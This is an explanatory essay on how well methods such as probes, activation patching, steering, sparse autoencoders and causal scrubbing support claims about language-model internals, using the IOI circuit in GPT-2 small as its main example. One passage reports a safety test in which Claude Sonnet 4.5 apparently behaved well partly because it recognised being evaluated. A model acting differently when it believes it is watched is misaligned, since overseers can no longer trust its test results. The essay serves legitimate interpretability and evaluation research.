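# Evidence standards for claims about the internals of AI models

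## Claims about model internals and the methods behind them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Engineers design the training procedure, but they do not choose the millions or billions of numbers that training produces and that determine what the network does, so researchers work backwards from the trained network. They make claims such as "this component represents a concept" or "this group of components performs a task", and they disagree about how much evidence such claims need.

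One of the best-known claims about model internals concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If a sentence first mentions that Mary and John visited a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed that 26 components called attention heads produce this answer by detecting that "John" occurs twice, suppressing that name and copying the other one to the output. Nobody can confirm this by inspecting the model, which consists of arrays of unlabelled numbers, so a researcher needs other evidence to justify saying that these heads carry out that procedure.

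### The task and the proposed algorithm

Wang and colleagues called the task indirect object identification, or IOI. Each prompt introduces two names and then repeats one as the subject of a second clause; the correct continuation is the other name. They generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model mainly by *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts. A difference of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, with the rest spread over all other possible tokens.

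A person could solve these prompts by listing the names so far (Mary, John, John), removing any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. The circuit has a class of heads for each step. *Duplicate token heads* operate at the second "John", where they attend to the first "John" and record its position. *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) move that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes later heads attend less to "John". *Name mover heads* then attend to the names, now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output.

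The circuit has four more classes of attention head. Previous token heads and induction heads give the model a second way to detect the repeated name. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, which "Interpretability in the Wild" speculates may be a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name mover heads do not normally copy the name, but they start to when a researcher disables the ordinary name movers.

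GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but the task is still used. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there is an existing circuit to compare against. The model answered 79.7% of the prompts correctly in that study. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier 99.3%, which measures only how often the model scores one name above the other.

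### What each method measures

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to study a network's internals. A researcher can break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess, or start from a concept and look for parts that correspond to it. Both approaches depend on a few methods.

An *activation* is the set of numbers that a network computes at some internal point while processing an input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text has a running list of such numbers called the residual stream. Every component reads from this list and adds its output to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that the list at any layer is the sum of the initial encoding of the text and everything that components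 have added since, so a researcher can split it up by contributor.

An *attention head* moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position it can read from, then brings in a transformed mixture of the information at those positions, in proportion to the weights. The weights show where the head draws its information from, but not what later components do with it. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) sit between the attention layers and process each position separately.

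A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a property from activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations at the second "John" in thousands of prompts, mix in prompts where no name recurs, and train a probe to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. If the probe does well on new prompts, the property is *decodable*, meaning a probe can recover it from the activations, whether or not the network uses it.

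*Ablation* means removing or overwriting a component's activation to see how the output changes. The result depends on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the activation's average value. They therefore used the component's average activation over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated while keeping the information that a name appears in that position.

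*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. If M is the logit difference, the effect of a head on a prompt is

effect = M(original run) − M(patched run),

and a large positive value means that the copied activation lacked something on which the right answer depended. Wang and colleagues developed a finer version, *path patching*, which replaces a head's output only along chosen connections and so separates its direct influence on a given component from influence that passes through other heads.

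*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. The researcher replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α its strength, and measures how much the behaviour changes. For example, researchers have found directions that make a chat model refuse harmless requests or stop refusing harmful ones.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to reconstruct a model's activations accurately by combining a few features from a large dictionary. They use it because single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. After training, a person or another language model names a feature by reading the texts on which it is active and describing what they have in common.

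A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, which is called *faithfulness*. The circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), for example, reproduces about 87% of the full model's logit difference.

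### Four kinds of claim

These methods support claims of very different strength, and papers often claim more than their methods support. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring pattern in which researchers observe a correlation and report it in causal language. A phrase like "the model tracks the repeated name" might express any of four separate claims.

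The least demanding claim is that **a property is decodable**, and observation is enough to support it. If a probe on one layer predicts whether a chat model will refuse a request, Joshi and colleagues accept the conclusion that refusal is decodable from that layer, but reject the further conclusion that the layer computes refusal. The probe would be just as accurate if an earlier layer encoded something else, such as the presence of a violent word, that affected both the activations under the probe and the decision to refuse.

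To claim that **a component affects the output**, a researcher has to intervene on it. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell sharply for three heads in the late layers, which established that those heads mattered on those prompts under that replacement. Replacing two other heads, the negative name movers, *raised* the logit difference. A large effect on the output can therefore reveal little about a component's function. It also doesn't show how far the finding extends. Joshi and colleagues point out that an intervention that changes refusal under test conditions may do nothing against a new jailbreak, a prompt built to get past the model's refusals.

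The claim that **a component represents a concept** combines the previous two claims. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the activations that predicts the concept and causally affects its expression. But several concepts usually vary together, so the researcher also has to find out which of them the component represents. In the IOI work, for example, when the duplicate token heads respond to the second "John", they might be passing on the name itself or the position where it first occurred, and ordinary prompts do not distinguish the two.

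Wang and colleagues built prompts that varied the name and its position separately, and patched in the output of these heads together with that of the induction heads. When the position information differed, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads downstream. When the name differed but the position stayed the same, it fell by less than 8% as much. This suggests that these heads mainly carry a position. After the ablations alone, it would have been natural to write, incorrectly, that "these heads represent the name John".

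Strong evidence that a model represents a concept in one structure does not rule out others. Barez and colleagues note that a direction which steers refusal may be only one of several structures through which a model encodes refusal. Joshi and colleagues compare the general problem to telling apart two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The two look and weigh the same, so a researcher needs a magnet to find the difference. Likewise, the interventions tried so far limit what a researcher can conclude about a component.

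The claim that **a circuit implements an algorithm** is the most demanding. It requires a representation claim for each class of component, evidence that information passes between them in the stated order, and evidence that together they account for the behaviour. It should also predict what happens on inputs that were not used to find the circuit. Wang and colleagues partly met each of these requirements. For instance, they computed what the name mover heads would output if they attended only to a single name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

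"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested the prediction that, if the model works by discarding repeated names, repeating both names should confuse it. When a sentence about Mary was added before the final clause, which already repeats John's name, the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The successful prediction supports the proposed algorithm, although the paper acknowledges that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

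The study did not intervene on MLPs when tracing the circuit, yet a side experiment showed that the model cannot do the task when all MLPs after the first are removed. For lack of time, the researchers also did not check whether the weights of the duplicate token heads compare one token with another. Their evidence therefore supports an account of what the attention heads contribute on one family of sentences, but leaves other necessary parts of the model unexplained. It does not establish the stronger claim that "GPT-2 small solves the task with this algorithm", although a hurried reader might remember the result that way.

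### Safety assessments and the missing standard

The difference matters little for a sentence about Mary and John, but it matters more now that developers include findings about internals in their safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published in September 2025, has a chapter on "white-box" investigations, which are studies of the model's internals. In the assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic used SAE features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a given prompt. Two months later, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported large-scale monitoring of activations on transcripts from training. The November 2026 system card also has a white-box section, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers under its own heading in a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

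The interpretation of a safety test can depend on a claim about what a model represents internally. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one such test, but it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers subtracted from its activations a direction that they took to represent awareness of being evaluated. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to 8%. If the direction does represent evaluation awareness, the original 0% was misleading. If subtracting it also disturbs something else, such as the model's general caution, the intervention itself could have caused part of the increase. The change in behaviour alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

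Regulators may face the same problem. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) proposes treating interpretability as infrastructure for governance, with circuit-level inspection giving auditors causal evidence they can verify. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers using circuit findings in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires, and argues that the evidence researchers currently produce falls short of what such documentation would need.

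The field has no agreed standard for judging claims about model internals. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that each was partly right and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare. Part of the problem is that researchers judge each method by different criteria. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers judge SAEs by how well and how sparsely they reconstruct activations, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering directions by how much behaviour they change, although people use all three to steer models.

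Researchers have proposed several remedies. One is to require that any claim about a component be supported by both a correlation with the concept and an intervention that changes the behaviour. Another is to treat a circuit as a hypothesis and run intervention tests that it could fail. A third is *triangulation*, in which a claim becomes more credible when methods likely to err in unrelated ways give the same result. A fourth is *evidence tiers* like those in medicine, where each named level of support requires a stated minimum of evidence. A reviewer could then place the IOI circuit at a level instead of accepting or rejecting it outright.

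The rival view is that combining several flawed tools does not produce a sound one, and that researchers would do better to validate a single method thoroughly, either on networks whose mechanism they already know or on practical tasks with measurable results. Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind have argued for testing on practical tasks. They would judge interpretability tools by their performance on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety goal, and put less weight on reverse engineering. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly agrees with them but notes that their plan does not explain how a researcher would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the safety goal.

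## Why correlation and intervention are both required

The case for requiring both correlation and intervention starts from philosophical accounts of what it means for a component to represent something. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three conditions. A pattern of activations represents a property, relative to some task, if the activations carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform the task, and the activations could at least in principle misrepresent the property on some input.

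The information condition is easy to meet. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, has a nearly identical one and defines it with mutual information:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z),

where R is the internal state, z is the feature, H(R) is the average uncertainty about R, and H(R | z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows z. Any value above zero will do. But almost everything correlates with almost everything else to some extent. A street map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, and also about which ink the printer had in stock. A driver uses only the information about the streets, which is why both philosophers add a condition about use.

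The misrepresentation condition is more controversial. Harding includes it because representation should explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation should explain why it fails. Yetman drops it, objecting that accuracy explains neither until we know how the system uses the representation. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right.

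This dispute matters less for experiments than it might seem, because activation patching deliberately causes misrepresentation. When Wang and colleagues copied position information from one prompt into another in GPT-2 small, the activations indicated the wrong position for the sentence being processed, which weakened the model's preference for the right name. A component that passes such a test has met Harding's third condition, that it can misrepresent.

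Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider the more specific claim that a language model has something like a belief. They set out four requirements, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: what a researcher decodes should be mostly true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the decoded beliefs should be logically consistent and should not change when someone rephrases a sentence.
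- *Uniformity*: the same decoding method should work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- *Use*: the model should use the representation to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein argue for requiring accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use partly because earlier probes failed. Azaria and Mitchell's probes distinguished true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but the data contained no negated sentences. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence alone is also insufficient, because many other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, are about as coherent as truth. Researchers can check accuracy, coherence and uniformity without changing anything inside the model, but checking use normally requires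 changing the representation and observing the effect on the output.

### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues apply these to model internals, using refusal as their running example. In the table, y is whether the model refuses and h is the representation at some layer.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
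|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does h predict refusal, so that p(y \| h) differs from p(y)? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | Whether the model represents or computes refusal there |
| Intervention | Does setting h to a chosen value h̃ change the refusal rate, so that p(y \| do(h := h̃)) differs from p(y)? | Changing h changes refusal under the tested conditions. | Whether this is *the* refusal mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
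| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak worked, what change to h would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run. | Whether it would do the same on other prompts |

The "do" means that the researcher sets h instead of only observing it. To estimate p(y | h), a researcher looks at runs in which h happened to take some value, and whatever produced that value may also have caused the refusal. To estimate p(y | do(h := h̃)), the researcher overwrites h, so earlier layers no longer determine it. Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder, such as observation, does not justify a claim on a higher rung, such as intervention.

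Joshi and colleagues classify the claim that an SAE feature corresponds to the concept in its label as counterfactual. The usual evidence, that the label predicts when the feature is active on new text, shows only an association. Even evidence of the kind a claim requires may not be enough, because of *identifiability*, the question of whether the evidence fits only one explanation. For example, ablating a circuit may change the behaviour without showing that the behaviour depends on that circuit alone.

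### Readable properties that are hard to steer

Probe accuracy can be a misleading guide to how a model answers. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026) reports results from probes trained on 22 open-weight models to predict the strength of evidence for medical claims. The dataset contained 20,611 claims, each with one of four evidence grades. The probes' median AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of a class above a random example from outside it, was 71.8%, compared with 44.8% when the labels were shuffled. The probes chose the right grade about 47% of the time, whereas the models themselves were right only about 22% of the time when asked for the grade.

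When Tayebi Arasteh steered six of the models along the grade direction, their stated certainty did not change significantly more, on average, than it did along random directions (p = 0.393). The response was steeper for the grade direction in only three of the six. These results don't establish that the models know how good the evidence is and don't say so.

A simpler explanation is that the probes were picking up vocabulary. A classifier given only the words and character sequences in each claim scored 78.9%, and adding the activations improved its score for none of the 22 models. Probes trained on two grading systems and tested on a third scored 52.0%, about chance. The probes worked best on the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, which would be unexpected if they were measuring medical understanding.

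In this case the comparison with word counts is stronger evidence than the steering result. The study draws no causal conclusion from the steering, and steering can fail for other reasons. The direction came from a regression fitted to predict the grade, but the study notes that in earlier work the difference between two groups' average activations was the kind of direction most causally implicated in behaviour.

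Surface vocabulary cannot explain every such gap. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in four models and five subject areas. They derived a direction for each parent category and measured how often it identified the right parent. They then intervened on prompts such as "Paris is part of" by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany, and counted a success if the model then assigned Germany a higher probability than France.

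In Qwen3 14B, decoding was correct for 80% of organisms and 85% of persons, but only 12% and 25% of the interventions worked. In Llama 3.2 3B, decoding was correct for 90% of organisms and 92% of persons, and 65% and 69% of the interventions worked, so the method can work. The probes did more than separate general categories from specific ones, because accuracy fell below 2% when Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels at the same level of the hierarchy.

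The examples were also limited to ones that the models answered correctly. Qwen3 14B therefore has some way of getting an organism's parent, but apparently it doesn't rely mainly on the directions that make the parent easy to decode. Or it may use these directions in a way that adding and subtracting vectors does not capture.

The study also complicates the uniformity requirement. When the researchers learned directions in one subject area and tested them in another, decoding often worked fairly well, but interventions succeeded much less often. A decoder that works across subjects is therefore weak evidence that the model *uses* one representation across them.

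### An effect through a dormant pathway

Interventions can mislead too. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how with a small network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is always zero, the output is just h₃, which equals x. The value h₁ also equals x, but they call it *causally disconnected* because the output ignores it. They call h₂ *dormant* because it never varies, but changing it would change the output.

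Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1, which gives an output of 1. The researcher then tries two interventions along each direction, steering with a strength of 1 and patching in the value from a run on x = 3. If patching transfers the input, the output should become 3.

| Direction | Does it vary with x? | Output after steering | Output after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | 1 | 1 |
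| h₂ | No | 3 | 1 |
| h₃ | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | Yes | 2.4 | 3 |

A probe would find x in h₁, where it has no effect. Steering along h₂ has the largest effect in the table, although h₂ carries no information about x. Each kind of evidence reveals a mistake that the other would not, which is the basic argument for requiring both.

The last row is the problem. The combined direction is v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). To patch along it, a researcher takes the activation from the x = 1 run and adds the difference between the two runs' projections onto v:

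patched activation = h(1) + (p(3) − p(1))v,

where h(1) = (1, 0, 1) and the projections are p(3) = 3/√2 and p(1) = 1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · v = (1, 1, 0), and the new activation is (2, 1, 1). The output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, exactly as if the network had received the other input. Yet h₃, which normally carries the signal, has not changed. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and wrote part of it into h₂, opening a route that the network never uses.

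Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of coordinates in this network is arbitrary. After a suitable rotation of the hidden layer, v becomes the direction that carries the signal, and the other two directions become the disconnected and dormant pair. The choice is less arbitrary in a transformer, because such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream.

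They found the same effect in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task. An MLP layer sits between the heads that send the position of the repeated name and the heads that receive it, and Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role to that layer. They used distributed alignment search, an optimisation method, to look in the layer for a single direction that, when patched, would make the model behave as if the names had swapped places. They measured success by how much the patch reduced the logit difference.

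Patching along the direction the researchers found cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. This is strange, because patching the whole layer replaces all 3,072 dimensions, including that direction. It can happen because the layer's output weights compress 3,072 hidden values into 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions don't affect the output. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, the effect shrank to 13.5%. The removed part had no effect alone, so most of the 46.7% came from combining the two parts.

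This result could also mean that the layer contains two real pathways for position that normally cancel out, and that the patch disturbs only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. Their analysis suggests that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components has a direction of this kind, and it would be odd for a network to have so many pairs of cancelling pathways.

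### Where the two-part rule fails

The combined direction in the small network passes both parts of the rule. Its projection is x/√2, so a probe could read the input from it perfectly, and patching along it gives the expected output. A patch can only work if the two runs differ along the patched direction, so a successful patch already guarantees some correlation. Also requiring a probe therefore adds little protection against this error.

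*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, extends the argument to SAE features. In its hypothetical example, a model has activations (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Later layers add the second and third values, so the output is 1 on A and 0 on B. An SAE feature responds to the sum of the first two values. It is active on A and inactive on B, so a label describing the difference between the inputs looks right. Patching along the feature's direction from A into B gives (1, 1, 0) and changes the output from 0 to 1, so the intervention looks right too. But the original difference in output between A and B comes entirely from the third value, which does not affect the feature and which the patch left unchanged.

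This example is constructed, and the survey does not suggest that trained SAEs generally behave this way. But the result in GPT-2 small shows that the same thing can happen in a real model, at least when an optimiser searches for directions with the desired effect.

The rule can also fail when the intervention tests the label too narrowly. Researchers typically confirm an SAE feature's label by steering at a single typical strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, varied the strength. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B had a label for disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". On questions about the model's identity, 87.5% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Strong suppression reduced this to 3.1%, which fits the label. Amplification should have kept the rate high, but it fell to 34.4% at a strength of +500, where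 the model instead began to talk like a contemplative philosopher, and to zero at +1000.

However, much of that text was repetitive. Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B at a strength of −200 left the text about as varied as normal. Disclaimers fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, and a researcher who counted only disclaimers would probably have considered the label confirmed. But the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice rose from 5.6% to 100%. The label described what the feature goes with in ordinary text, but not the larger effect of changing it.

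It is unclear how common this is. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and found no further coherent case, though they attribute this to the model's text breaking down at the strengths where its style changed. Their study is better evidence that a check at one strength can mislead than that it usually does. Researchers can guard against this fairly easily by steering at several strengths in both directions and looking for changes other than the one in the label.

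### Checking the natural pathway

Steering at more strengths would not expose the dormant pathway, because the problem there is the route the signal takes, not the feature's label. The two-part rule also needs a check that the *unmodified* model's computation passes through the proposed feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues call this a natural-pathway check, and in their example it takes three calculations. Patching only the first value from A into B gives (2, 0, 0) and an output of 0. Patching only the second changes nothing, because it is zero on both inputs. Patching only the third gives (0, 0, 1) and an output of 1. The feature reads only the first two values, so the claim that it carries the model's signal is wrong.

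In a real MLP layer, a researcher can compute which part of a direction the output weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues recommend removing that part and patching again. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion. They also compare how much each part varies across ordinary prompts, since a dormant part should hardly vary. Checking that the model naturally produces the patched-in value is not enough. In the small network, the projection 3/√2 occurs on every run with x = 3, but the full activation (2, 1, 1) never occurs because h₂ is always zero.

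Negative results also need careful interpretation. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may have redundant pathways, so ablating a feature it uses may make no difference. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw something similar in Qwen. Suppressing any one of three features at moderate strength left unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe, intact. When they suppressed all three at once, 7 of 72 outputs kept their sentence structure but had meaningless codes in place of content. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount produced such codes in only 6 of 2,400 outputs.

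Makelov and colleagues also give an example of a direction that passes. They ran the same search on the residual stream, just before the name mover heads read from it. Patching along the direction they found reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to make the model prefer the wrong name in about three quarters of cases. After they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction was still 127.5%. They then derived a second direction without optimising for the model's answer, by calculating which change to the residual stream would most shift the name movers' attention from one name to the other. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 111.5%.

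This second derivation was possible because Wang and colleagues had already identified which heads receive the position signal. For most features, nobody has that information, so a researcher who wants to check the natural pathway must first identify at least part of a circuit.

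## Testing a proposed circuit by intervention

A proposed circuit is testable because it implies that the rest of the model does not perform the task. If 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small perform the indirect object identification (IOI) task, overwriting the other heads should leave the behaviour largely intact. If the hypothesis also specifies what information each head carries, researchers can replace a head's activation with its activation on a different input that shares that information. This should also leave the behaviour largely intact. Researchers developed most of these tests between 2022 and 2024, and later work has mostly refined or challenged them.

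### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In 2022, Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the average logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's) after ablating everything outside C. M \ K is the model with a set of components K ablated, and C \ K is the circuit without K.

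*Faithfulness* means that the circuit performs about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, hence the figure of 87%.

A faithful circuit can still be missing half the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either can produce the right answer alone. A researcher who finds only C₁ will measure perfect faithfulness. The omission shows up after ablating C₁, because the proposed circuit then has nothing left while the model still succeeds through C₂. *Completeness* therefore requires that, for every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

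|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small. In other words, the same damage should affect the circuit and the model equally.

*Minimality* means that the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each component v, there must be some set K of other circuit components for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The set K is needed because of redundancy. In a circuit made up of both C₁ and C₂, removing a part of C₁ changes nothing while C₂ still works, so the researcher has to ablate C₂ first.

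GPT-2 small has this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup name mover heads took over. They identified the backup heads by their direct effect on the output after the ablation. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, two had attended equally to both names, and two had mostly copied the wrong name. Wang and colleagues guessed that this redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks that tolerate damage, but they did not test this.

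Backup heads make a simple necessity test misleading. A researcher who saw only the 5% drop would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they do most of the copying in the intact model. The ablation measured how well the rest of the model performs without them. Path patching a head's direct connection to the output is more informative here, because later heads don't receive the changed activation and so can't compensate for it.

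Wang and colleagues could not check completeness exhaustively, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. They tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and a search that built up a subset one head at a time to make the incompleteness score as high as possible. The random subsets and whole classes gave small scores. The search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain them. Every head met the minimality criterion, but the least important changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

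*Interpretability in the Wild* also tested a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the negative name movers, which push against the right answer. This circuit was more faithful than the full one, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's. But ablating random subsets of heads, or whole classes of them, damaged it much more than it damaged the model. A test of faithfulness alone would therefore have favoured the smaller circuit despite its known omissions.

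### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which heads matter but not what they compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method for testing both. The researcher writes down a graph of the model's computation, a simpler graph of the proposed explanation, and a mapping from each step of the explanation to a part of the model. Together these determine which activations should be interchangeable.

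For example, suppose a model receives three numbers and must report whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, and D combines the two results. Component C and the third number play no role. Now compare the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4):

- A's activations should be interchangeable, because the first number is greater than 3 in both inputs.
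- B's activations need not be, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.
- D's activations should be interchangeable, because the combined answer is "yes" for both.
- C's activation could come from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows, all in the same run:

1. Choose a random reference input from the dataset.
2. Start at the output and look at the components that feed into it. For each one that matters under the hypothesis, choose a random input that agrees with the reference input on whatever that component supposedly computes.
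3. For the components that do not matter under the hypothesis, use their activations on an unrestricted random input.
4. Treat each input chosen in step 2 as the new reference for that component, and repeat the process on whatever feeds into it, until reaching the model's input.
5. Compute the output from the resulting mixture of activations. Average over many repetitions and compare the result with the unmodified model.

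If the hypothesis is correct, the model should perform as well as before. Redwood Research measured this with the loss L, which is lower when predictions are better:

performance recovered = (L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model),

where L_shuffled is the loss after randomly shuffling the right answers.

The researchers first tested a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They hypothesised that three heads supply the answer, two by checking that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third by checking that no parenthesis closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% when they added a claim about how the first two heads get their information, 84% when they instead added a claim about the third head, and 72% when they added both. More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because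 they allow more replacements, each of which can go wrong. A vague hypothesis can therefore outscore a detailed one without being a better explanation.

They also tested induction heads, which continue repeated text by predicting B after a sequence like "A B … A". A simple account of these heads in a two-layer model recovered only 35% of performance. The score rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include several other routes for information.

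Variengien, one of the researchers who found the IOI circuit, later applied causal scrubbing to it. The model kept 50% of the logit difference, compared with 87% in the original faithfulness test. It kept 22% in a stricter version that preserved only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit. The results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points.

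Variengien gave two explanations for the lower scores. One is that replacing activations with those from a random sentence does more damage than replacing them with averages. The other is that the original test ablated whole heads, so the remaining heads could still exchange information along connections outside the proposed circuit. Variengien concluded that the 87% overstated how good the explanation was, but that the new scores were not low enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims.

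It is hard to say what score would be good enough. A few months after the method came out, one of its developers described being "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers. An explanation can also score a high percentage despite large failures. A later review, posted under Redwood Research's account of the IOI work, gives the example of a model with a loss of 2.1 on a task where chance gives 10. An explanation with a loss of 2.6 recovers 93.7% of the performance. But a model a hundredth or a thousandth of the size might also achieve 2.6, in which case the explanation could be missing everything that distinguishes the larger model.

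### Hypothesis tests on six circuits

Comparing such scores with a baseline is one way to give them meaning. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests with a 5% significance level. Below, s is the score on one input, such as the logit difference.

**Preserved behaviour.** If the circuit is as good as the model, each should beat the other about half the time. The null hypothesis is

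|P(s(circuit) > s(model)) − ½| < 0.1.

The test statistic is the distance between ½ and the share of inputs on which the circuit scores higher.

**Localisation.** If the circuit alone performs the task, the model should retain no information relevant to the task when the circuit is removed. The null hypothesis is that the scores of the model without the circuit are statistically independent of the full model's scores. Shi and colleagues measured dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which also detects non-linear relationships, and compared the result with the values they got after shuffling the full model's scores between inputs.

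**Minimality.** The effect of a connection is the average absolute change in the circuit's score after removing it. For a baseline, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a connection from one of them. The null hypothesis is that more than 90% of these presumably irrelevant connections have a smaller effect than the connection under test, and the test statistic is the observed proportion that do. The circuit fails if the test rejects the null hypothesis for any connection, after a correction for testing many connections.

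In each test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit has the ideal property, and the circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis. A small or noisy dataset therefore makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests for preserved behaviour and localisation would miss a faulty circuit.

They tested two hard-coded circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models:

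| Circuit | Task | Preserved behaviour | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr-R (hard-coded) | Reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Tracr-P (hard-coded) | Compute the proportion of x's so far | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (two-layer model) | Continue repeated text | Fail | Pass | Pass |
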